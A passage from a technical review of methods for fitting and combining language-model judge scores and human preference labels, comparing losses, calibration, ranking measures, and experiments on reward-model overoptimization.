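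The preprint also includes a much larger judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which the team used without fitting. Its squared error on the summaries was 5.143, nearly twice that of the fitted Prometheus model, but its Kendall correlation was higher, at 0.380 against 0.214. The large judge is therefore the better choice for picking the best of several summaries, despite its larger squared error. Its scores have a correlation of 0.448 with the ratings, so fitting a straight line to them would reduce the squared error to about 2.3 without changing the order of the summaries.

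Some of the apparent damage to the rankings may come from how Kendall's correlation handles ties. The raw judge gives whole-number scores, so many pairs of summaries are tied, while the linear model's decimal predictions put almost every pair in some order. The usual version of Kendall's correlation partly excludes ties from its denominator. Breaking ties at random adds as many right orderings as wrong ones but enlarges the denominator, which multiplies the correlation by the square root of the share of untied pairs. If 38% of the pairs were tied, this alone would reduce 0.272 to 0.214. With Prometheus, the ordinary correlation rose slightly, from 0.317 to 0.323, which suggests that the model lost little or no information. With Llama, it fell from 0.277 to 0.225, so the harm was probably real in that case.

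The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss either. The classification model receives the judge's probability for every score, while the linear model receives only the score. More importantly, the classification model outputs its most probable rating, which is a poor choice for minimising squared error. Using the mean of its predicted distribution might have removed much of the difference without retraining.

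Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) object in *TRACT* that developers usually fine-tune judges with cross-entropy, which ignores the fact that scores are numbers. Their method keeps the judge's written reasoning but trains the score by applying squared error directly to the mean. In the August 2026 journal version of their paper, Sahoo and colleagues describe their small fitted models as competitive with this kind of fine-tuning. They also limit their main claim, that the fitted models consistently beat the original judges, to the measures each model was trained to optimise.

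### Changing the scale without changing the order

*Quantiles, Not Points* measures error and ranking separately in a larger experiment. It tests 17 ways of converting a judge's scores to the human scale, with four judges (including GPT-5 and Kimi K3) and five datasets of human ratings. Fourteen of the methods had significantly lower error than the raw scores, but the median Spearman correlation, another measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.494 both before and after conversion.

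Many of these methods could not have produced a different result, because a rule that never converts a higher score to a lower value cannot reverse the order of two answers. With an aggregator that combines several judges, changing the weights can change which answer comes first. A lower error is therefore even weaker evidence about the aggregator's ranking, which could have improved or deteriorated.

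The paper favours quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score with the human rating at the same percentile. If a judge's 4 is at the 30th percentile of its scores, and the 30th percentile of human ratings is 3, the 4 becomes a 3. The converted scores are spread about as widely as the human ratings, whereas minimising squared error shrinks them towards the mean.

A simple calculation shows what each method gives up. Suppose scores and ratings are normally distributed with correlation r, and the ratings have variance s². The average squared errors are

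- (1 − r²)s² for the best straight-line fit,
- 2(1 − r)s² for quantile matching,
- s² for always guessing the mean.

With r = 0.494, the mean squared error is 0.76s² for the straight line, 1.01s² for quantile matching and s² for a constant guess. Quantile matching is slightly worse than the constant guess, even though it ranks the answers exactly as well as the straight line.

However, the straight line predicts too few extreme ratings. Its predictions have only 49% of the spread of the ratings. About 7% of the ratings are more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, but only 0.1% of the predictions are. A developer who counted predictions below that point would conclude that users almost never strongly dislike an answer. Quantile matching gets this proportion right, though it often puts the wrong answers below that point. It suits a report on how satisfied users are overall, while squared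 error is better for predicting the rating of a particular answer.

### The mean or the most likely score

When asked for a score from 1 to 9, a language model assigns a probability to each number. Most software keeps only the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using that score with using the mean of the distribution. In one illustration, two stories both have 5 as their most likely score, but their means are 3.84 and 3.31, so only the mean can be used to rank them.

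Four judges were tested on pairs of answers with a known human preference, with a tie counting as half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across different prompts and subsets of the data. The table shows the RewardBench results when judges scored each answer separately and gave no reasoning.

| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
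| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Ties explain nearly all of the difference between the first and last rows. With GPT-4o, the most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Because a tie counts as half a point, this adds 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. With Llama, 35% of pairs were tied and the mean was right on 69% of them, which adds 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. So the mean helps mainly because it preserves slight preferences that are lost when scores are whole numbers.

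Wang and colleagues also asked for scores on a finer scale, from 1 to 99. The accuracy of the rounded mean rose to 86.5% for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama, close to that of the exact mean, but that of the most likely score did not improve for either model.

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring can remove much of this information. When Llama wrote an explanation first, the average standard deviation of its distributions fell from 10.1% of the scale to 6.0%, and the accuracy of the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that following one line of reasoning removes the model's initial uncertainty.

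They also tried a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the distribution extends below the mean. For answer A, with 70% of ratings at 8 and 30% at 1, this subtracts 2.7 and lowers the score from 5.9 to 3.2. Answer B stays at 7. The cautious mean was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on RewardBench, at 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. The gains are small, but they are some evidence that the low ratings in a judge's distribution deserve extra weight.

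Using the mean instead of the most likely answer also helps on ratings. Hashemi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how satisfied a user would be with a real conversation, on a scale from 1 to 4. Using the mean reduced the typical error from 1.186 to 0.901 and raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.106 to 0.143. Even so, the error was larger than the 0.82 from guessing the average rating every time, so GPT-3.5 was still a poor judge of satisfaction.

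When a judge answers several questions, the full distributions may matter less. *SAJA* (2026), which fits a small model to rubric scores, reports a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings from whole-number scores and 0.37 from full distributions. On a dataset of news summaries, using several rubric scores instead of one raised the correlation much more, from 0.60 to 0.74. One plausible reason is that a weighted sum of several whole numbers rarely produces a tie.

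### Training on the distribution, then taking the mean

*LLM-Rubric* combines the two approaches by training with cross-entropy and then taking the mean of the predicted distribution. This slightly outperformed squared error in a pilot, but Hashemi and colleagues published no figures for it, so the pilot is only weak evidence for cross-entropy.

The figures for the finished network also have a problem. On simulated conversations, the network's typical error was 0.396, compared with 0.82 for a constant guess. It should therefore explain

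1 − (0.396/0.82)² = 77%

of the variance, and Hashemi and colleagues do say that it explains about three quarters. But a model that explains 77% of the variance must have a correlation of at least √0.77 = 0.88 with the ratings, and the reported correlation is 0.401. With a correlation that low, the typical error could not be less than 0.75.

The mismatch probably does not come from calculating a correlation for each rater and averaging the results. That method would ignore differences between generous and harsh raters, even though predicting those differences would reduce the network's error. But the paper describes the correlation as a test of ranking all pairs of a conversation and a rater, which implies a single calculation over all the data. The mismatch also appears in a version with no parameters for individual raters. On real conversations, that version had an error of 0.601, which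 requires a correlation of at least 0.68, but the reported correlation is 0.198.

On the simulated conversations, the reported error and correlation agree for a network that used only the question about overall satisfaction. Its error of 0.801 implies a correlation of about 0.21, close to the reported 0.198. So the conflict arises when the network uses all nine questions, but the published figures don't show whether the errors or the correlations are wrong. Hashemi and colleagues released their code and data, so someone could recalculate both. Until someone does, a typical error below 0.5 is not a safe benchmark for other aggregators.

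Removing the parameters for individual raters made both measures worse. The error on real conversations rose from 0.422 to 0.601, and the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.198. Cross-entropy had only a slight advantage in the pilot, so on these data, modelling how each person uses the scale apparently mattered much more than the choice of loss.

A numerical loss can fail when the categories are not in order. One rubric question asked whether a conversation had the right number of turns, with 1 meaning too many, 2 too few and 3 about right. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 3, the mean is 2, so the prediction is "too few", which no rater chose. Cross-entropy training is unaffected because it treats the answers as separate categories, but taking the mean afterwards causes the error. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge the mistake and note that swapping labels 2 and 3 would fix it. "About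 right" would then be in the middle of the scale, and the same raters would average 1.5, halfway between "too many" and "about right".

They also sketch an ordinal version of the network, with separate cut-offs for each rater, but do not test it. It would suit raters who agree about the answers and differ only in where they draw the line between a 3 and a 4.

### Pooling judges with a Huber loss

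*JudgeMoE* also works with full distributions. A small network sets the six judges' weights for each answer. The method then takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each score, rescales the results to sum to 1, and outputs the mean of the resulting distribution. Liu and colleagues trained the weights with a Huber loss on the difference between this output and the human rating.

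Combining judges' distributions with a geometric mean lets any one judge nearly rule out a score by giving it a low probability. Suppose one judge puts 10% on a score of 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5, while another puts 50% on 3, 49% on 4 and 1% on 5. Ordinary averaging leaves 15.5% on 5, but an equally weighted geometric mean leaves only 6.7%. The geometric mean therefore favors scores that all the judges find plausible, but it also lets one bad judge distort the result more.

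It is unclear whether the Huber loss did anything that squared error would not have done. The team rescaled all ratings and predictions to between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1. With a threshold of 1, a common software default, the Huber loss is exactly half the squared error. On a five-point scale, a one-point error becomes 0.25, so only a threshold below 0.5 would reduce the influence of a two-point error. The paper lists the learning rate, batch size and other settings but not the threshold, and its tests of alternative designs don't vary the loss, so its results are not evidence for robust losses.

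The paper does provide another example of error and ranking pointing in different directions. These are averages over its ten main test settings, with errors on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Method | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.304 | 0.272 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.341 | 0.298 |
| Best single judge | 0.341 | 0.278 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 | 0.189 |

The fixed weights give less influence to judges with large or overlapping errors. These weights rank answers better than equal weights do but have a larger absolute error. JudgeMoE is best on both measures, but its lead over the fixed weights in ranking could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.085). Its lead in absolute error is much larger, partly because only JudgeMoE learned to match the human scale.

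On translation ratings, JudgeMoE was well calibrated but ranked the translations poorly. When the judges scored translations from 1 to 5, its rank correlation was 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. Averaged over this scale and a 1-to-10 scale, the gap between its predicted scores and the actual scores in groups of similar predictions was 0.053, compared with 0.148 for the best single judge. Good calibration is possible without good ranking because a model that gave every translation the average score would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them.

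One judge's scores correlated negatively with the human ratings of these translations. The network's learned weight for that judge averaged just 0.006, but the ranking was still poor. Retraining with only the two judges that did best on separate validation data raised the correlation with the human ratings to 0.165.

Adding a good judge can also make a ranking worse. COMET, a program built to evaluate translations, had a rank correlation of 0.433 by itself on the 1-to-10 scale. When Liu and colleagues added it to a panel of three language models, the correlation rose from 0.203 to 0.393 with equal weights but fell from 0.247 to 0.162 with weights trained to reduce rating error. They suggest that COMET's distributions didn't match those of the language models. Because training to reduce rating error can produce a worse ranking than equal weights, a developer who needs a ranking should compare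 candidate models by rank correlation on held-out ratings, even if training minimises squared error.

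## Experiments comparing losses on human comparisons

Ratings and comparisons usually come from different people judging different answers, so if a model trained on ratings beats one trained on comparisons, the reason may be the data instead of the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both kinds of label for the same answers. Three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of two answers to a prompt on a scale from 0 to 4, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie.

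### The same answers, rated and compared

The two kinds of label had a correlation of 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured small differences that a five-point scale misses.

The team trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on each kind of label. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs ranked correctly, averaged over four categories.

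| Loss | Trained directly | Trained after regression on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7, and the one trained on ratings scored 93.0. A score near 93% on this many prompts has a standard error of about half a point, so the two are effectively tied. Training on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7, which is only slightly better evidence of a gain. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates, tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the highest score, which makes every figure somewhat too high. They later removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, and the 93.7 fell to 93.3.

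The gain from the second stage probably came from new information in the comparisons. When Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and used those for the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2, which they attribute to the scale of the Bradley-Terry scores. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, while the labels lie between 0 and 4, so a regression that starts from such a model begins with very large errors.

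RewardBench only tests whether a model can order two answers to the same prompt, a task that suits training on comparisons. A rating model's scores also have a fixed meaning, with 4 meaning perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores did not, since an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A developer who wants to discard all answers below some standard therefore needs ratings, even though the two methods tied on RewardBench.

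Ratings may have a larger advantage for images than for text. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes two datasets about the look of images, one of ratings and one of comparisons, with images from the same models. Training against the reward model learned from ratings gave finer texture and fewer artifacts than training against the one learned from comparisons. But the images and annotations were not matched one to one, so this test is less controlled than the one on text.

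RewardBench is now out of date. Scores above 90 leave little room for improvement, and GPT-4 wrote some of the "correct" labels in the benchmark's hardest chat category. A rival model, Skywork, beat Wang and colleagues' best model by 11 to 19 points on the parts GPT-4 labelled, but by only about 1 to 2 points on the parts people labelled. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used it to test language-model judges. Most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% of those right, compared with 50% on the original.

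### Three ways to use the strength of a preference

Plain Bradley-Terry training ignores how much better the winner was. Let z again be the winner's score minus the loser's, ℓ(z) the logistic loss, and m the recorded strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The older ways of including strength are

- the margin loss, ℓ(z − m), which asks for a bigger gap when the preference is stronger,
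- the scaled loss, m × ℓ(z), which gives strong preferences more weight,
- the soft-label loss, pℓ(z) + (1 − p)ℓ(−z), which treats a strong preference as a more certain one, for example with p = 0.95 for "much better" and 0.75 for "slightly better".

The choice of loss can change which answer gets the higher score. Suppose seven people find answer A slightly better than answer B, and three others, who noticed a flaw in A, find B much better. The table shows the gap between the two scores that minimizes each loss.

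| Loss | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.85 |
| Margin | 1.31 |
| Soft label | 0.16 |
| Scaled | −0.25 |

The scaled loss counts a strong preference as three votes, so B wins by nine votes to seven. The soft-label loss averages the probabilities. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) shows that this is possible because cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on an average label is the same as training on the separate labels.

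Surprisingly, the margin loss puts A further ahead than the plain loss does, although the people with strong opinions prefer B. This happens because the pull of one label can never exceed 1. At a gap of 0.85, the pull of each of the three dissenters is already 0.70, so a margin of 3 can't add much. The pull of each of the seven others is only 0.30, and even a margin of 1 raises that a lot.

Many dissenting judgments are removed before training. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, averaged and rounded them, and dropped the pair if those three were too far apart or averaged to about zero. Suppose five people judge A and B, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw. If at most two notice it, which happens 84% of the time, the three most similar judgments are all "A is slightly better", and no loss can recover the objection.

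The filter raised the benchmark score. Keeping the pairs with a wide spread lowered it from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every judgment lowered it to 92.3, so most of what the filter removes may well be carelessness. Agreement between annotators also rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, because keeping the most similar judgments and dropping disputed pairs would raise agreement even if the outliers were right.

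### Treating winners and losers separately

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a developer who only needs to rank answers doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. The paper's alternative is to label every winner 1 and every loser 0, discard the pairings, and train an ordinary binary classifier, using its log-odds as the score. The classifier estimates the probability that an answer beats a random opponent, which rises with the answer's quality.

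More than 12,000 experiments covered six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of people, and between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. Each trained score was used to pick the best of 500 answers, and the original reward model then rated the chosen answer. Bradley-Terry models did better than classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they did better than the Bradley-Terry models.

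Human labels probably contain more than 10% errors, which would favour the classifiers. However, the simulated annotators made mistakes mainly on close pairs and were never biased towards one kind of answer, so the experiments don't measure the effect of biases that annotators share.

Ignoring the pairs can also distort how an aggregator weighs truthfulness against clarity. Some prompts are easy, and all their answers get high truthfulness scores, including the losers. In a classifier trained without the pairings, this variation between prompts acts as noise and shrinks the weight on truthfulness. If clarity scores vary less between prompts, clarity keeps more of its weight. Bradley-Terry training avoids this distortion because the effect of the prompt cancels within each pair.

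Sun and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts, which improved the trained scores, especially when the answers to a single prompt were all of similar quality. Such comparisons could also determine the constant that comparisons within a single prompt leave undetermined. A reward model can make them by comparing two numbers, but a person would have to judge, for example, whether a poem is better as a poem than a piece of tax advice is as tax advice. The study did not test whether people can do this reliably.

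### Training on both at once

Zhang and colleagues trained one network with two outputs. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train one output on comparisons, and squared error to train the other on ratings of several qualities. Because both outputs depend on the same internal features, each kind of label can also improve the output trained on the other kind.

With a small Gemma model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the comparison output scored 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for plain Bradley-Terry training and 69.5 for the best other method. The rating output improved more, from 55.8 to 65.4 with Gemma and from 66.0 to 79.9 with a Mistral model.

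The joint model had an unfair advantage because it learned from two datasets, while the basic versions learned from one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons plus pairs made from the ratings would show how much the second loss adds. The experiment shows that a developer with few ratings and many comparisons should train on both. It also shows that small modifications have unstable effects. Label smoothing raised the plain model's score from 68.2 to 70.6 with 400,000 comparisons but lowered it from 64.2 to 61.1 with 40,000.

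### Learning the cut-offs between levels

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses all need someone to choose numbers that the data don't supply, such as a margin of 3 or a probability of 0.95 for "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues replace these numbers with learned cut-offs by applying the ordinal model to the gap between two answers' scores. Six cut-offs divide the possible gaps into seven bands, from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better". In their main version, the cut-offs are symmetric, so "A is much better than B" requires a gap of the same size as "B is much worse than A".

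As with ratings, the spacing of the cut-offs can decide whether A or B comes first. For the ten raters above, with evenly spaced cut-offs, the best gap puts A ahead by 0.87 when the cut-offs are two units apart and by 0.10 when they are one unit apart. When they are half a unit apart, B is ahead by 0.17.

The team tested six losses on three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama, Mistral and Zephyr. They trained each model separately on the comparisons from HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. RM-Bench, a second benchmark, includes pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The averages below are over the six combinations of model and dataset.

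| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times best, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric cut-offs | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric cut-offs | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric ordinal loss has the best average on both benchmarks, but its lead depends heavily on the model. With Llama and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3 on RewardBench, compared with 80.2 for the best of the three older losses. With Zephyr and the same data, it scored 76.8, below the soft-label loss at 80.7, but the soft-label loss was the worst of the six losses with the other two models on HelpSteer2.

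On RewardBench, the lead over the scaled loss averages 1.7 points across the six combinations, with a standard error of about 1.6. Excluding Llama on HelpSteer2, the lead is only 0.4 points. The team ran each experiment with a single random seed, so they have no direct measure of how much results vary between runs. These main comparisons also omit plain Bradley-Terry, the obvious baseline.

The ordinal model can also predict how strong a preference will be. On 448 unseen comparisons from HelpSteer2, it chose the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. This is clearly better than always answering "about equal", which would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. These baseline figures come from Wang and colleagues' description of the dataset, in which 22% of pairs average to a tie and another 33% to a slight preference.

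Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the cut-offs had to be learned during training, by adding them afterwards to models trained with the three older losses. The best of these models was exactly right 16.1% of the time and within one level 48.7% of the time. They conclude that joint training is essential. But these results are worse than always answering "about equal", which suggests that something was wrong with the baselines. The team trained the models for five passes over the data, then fitted the cut-offs to the models' scores on that same data. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models overfitted after a single pass. An overfitted model separates its training pairs much more clearly than new ones, so cut-offs fitted to the training pairs will be wrong for new pairs. Fitting them on new comparisons would be a fairer test.

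### Corrupting the comparisons

The team then corrupted a growing share of the HelpSteer2 training labels and retrained the symmetric ordinal model with Llama. One kind of corruption moved a label up or down by one level, and the other replaced it with a random level. The table shows RewardBench averages.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
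| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level, with either direction equally likely, did no visible harm. This is a mild form of random noise, because the errors mostly cancel and a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses the winner. The paper instead calls it systematic noise and says that the learned cut-offs absorb it. The results range from 80.8 to 84.6 with no trend, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. This spread is larger than most of the differences between losses.

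Random replacement hurt performance more, and with every label replaced the model was close to guessing. With half the labels replaced, it still scored 75.7. This is less surprising given that a random level indicates the wrong winner three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences. Theory predicts that the order can be preserved despite these reversals.

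A harder test would shift every label towards the longer answer, a bias that shared cut-offs cannot correct. Symmetric cut-offs can't even represent a general lean towards the second answer. Wang and colleagues found this lean in their data, where annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The team also corrupted labels for only one loss, so its test doesn't show that an ordinal loss tolerates noise better than the other losses.

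### Did the errors really shrink by 87%?

Afsharrad and colleagues report one much larger effect. For pairs where a model ranked the worse answer first, they measured how far that answer's score exceeded the better answer's. The gap averaged 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry and 0.50 for the symmetric ordinal loss, which is 87% lower. They conclude that the ordinal model is wrong mostly on close calls, where it has little confidence.

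The two averages are in different units. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten changes no ranking but makes every error ten times as large. Plain Bradley-Terry training tends to keep widening the gaps between scores, while the penalty on the ordinal model's cut-offs also limits its scores. If the plain model's gaps were typically 7.6 times as wide, scale alone would account for the whole 87%. A ratio that large is plausible, given the 36-point range of scores in Wang and colleagues' best model. Dividing each model's errors by the typical size of its gaps would show whether the models differ in more than scale.

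A smaller scale is also no safer by itself, because when a developer trains a language model against a score, multiplying both the score and the penalty weight λ by the same number leaves the ideal result unchanged. It would be more useful to know that the scoring model's errors are small compared with its correct gaps, but the study doesn't report that.

The number of errors, which does not depend on the scale, fell from 433 to 282. However, 282 errors on 2,985 pairs is an accuracy of 90.6%, while this model's average in the main results is 84.3%. That average weights the four categories equally regardless of size, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

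### The loss beside everything else

In the matched test, the best and worst Bradley-Terry losses differed by 1.2 points. Changing the starting model had a larger effect. The same regression method, trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, scored 88.8 with Llama-3 and 92.4 with Llama-3.1.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that models trained on its comparisons were over 5% more accurate on two benchmarks than the same starting model trained on the best earlier dataset. Wang and colleagues cite a larger difference in RewardBench's hardest chat category, where a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters scored at most 60% after training on any of three older human datasets and above 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

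Two teams also got very different results from the same loss on nearly the same comparisons. The scaled loss scored 92.7 in the matched test and 75.7 in the ordinal study's Llama experiment. The second team used a model about a ninth of the size, kept the tied pairs and trained for eight passes instead of one. Any of these differences could affect the score more than the choice between a margin and a scaling factor does.

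The loss still determines whether strong minority objections count, as with answers A and B. A benchmark average is unlikely to reveal this if such pairs are rare. The loss also determines whether scores have a meaning outside a single prompt.

None of these experiments fitted a small aggregator to the scores of several judges. With only 11 weights, overfitting would be much less of a problem, and the quality of the judges would matter instead of the quality of the starting model. Fitting an aggregator takes seconds, so a developer can try every loss on hundreds of random splits and check whether the differences between losses are larger than the differences between splits.

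## Experiments and deployments in which the fitted score was optimised

Optimising a fitted score produces new answers that nobody has labelled. To check whether these answers are really better, researchers need the true value of thousands of them at every stage of the optimisation. Collecting that many human judgments costs too much, so most experiments use a large reward model in place of human labellers.

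### The standard design and the 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern that most later studies follow:

1. Choose a large reward model as the "gold" model. Its score counts as the true preference.
2. Let the gold model label pairs of answers, and train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels.
3. Optimise a language model's answers against the proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
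4. Record both the proxy score and the gold score along the way.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 10,000 were reserved for testing. Each label favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random noise.

The proxy score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in gold score closely followed

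d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α measures how much early optimisation gains, and β measures how quickly the gains diminish. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. If β is 0.1 instead, the peak is at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n sampling would never reach it in practice, though reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n does.

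Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. The formula held, which is much stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to find it.

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out labels reached similar gold scores when used to pick the best of 1,000 answers.

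A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It only kept the model from moving as far, much as ending training early would, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

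Fresh labels should help with such errors. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives a total gain of

k × (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of relabelling. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it.

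*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits language models trained directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

All of these experiments treat the judgments of the gold model or GPT-4 as correct. They therefore measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

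### How the peak depends on the number of labels

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula for the effect of data. Suppose true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons, and the optimised model has a KL divergence of K from the original. They prove that the average gain in true score is at most

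σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that any given answer is a possible response to the prompt at hand.

The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Even a developer who knew each answer's exact value could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With p = 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by 37%.

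They also construct a proxy that comes within a constant factor of this limit. For best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so the two results suggest that the useful number of candidates grows somewhere between √M and M. Optimising the constructed proxy further never lowers the average true score, because the proxy is an exact predictor in the sense used earlier. A fall in the gold score therefore has to come from imperfect fitting.

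To test the formula, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Then they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For each proxy size, they fitted several curves to the peak scores of ten models.

They repeated the test for the two smaller proxies with noisy labels, drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry model. This flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The table shows the R² of each curve for best-of-n sampling.

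| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The abstract's figure of 97% to 99% applies only to clean labels. With noisy labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963 across both proxies and both optimisation methods.

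Returns clearly diminish as labels accumulate, with or without noise. On the fitted √log M curve, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because √log M and log M fit equally well for the smallest proxy, though √log M fit significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels.

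The experiment measures how the results depend on the amount of data, which was missing in 2022, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so datasets with more labels also had more prompts and more training steps. The proxy trained for one step on the smallest dataset, which had two prompts, and for 500 steps on the largest, which had 1,000. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training.

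The noise was also milder than you might expect from a flip rate of 33.6%. The Bradley-Terry model flips labels mainly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, and it does so without biasing them towards any kind of answer. R² measures only how well the curve fits, not how far the noise lowered the peaks.

Aouad and colleagues also chose n by looking at the gold score, which a developer cannot see. They tested best-of-n sampling and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers, but they didn't train a language model against the proxies or use human labels.

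### Does accuracy on held-out labels predict the result?

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to its performance in best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

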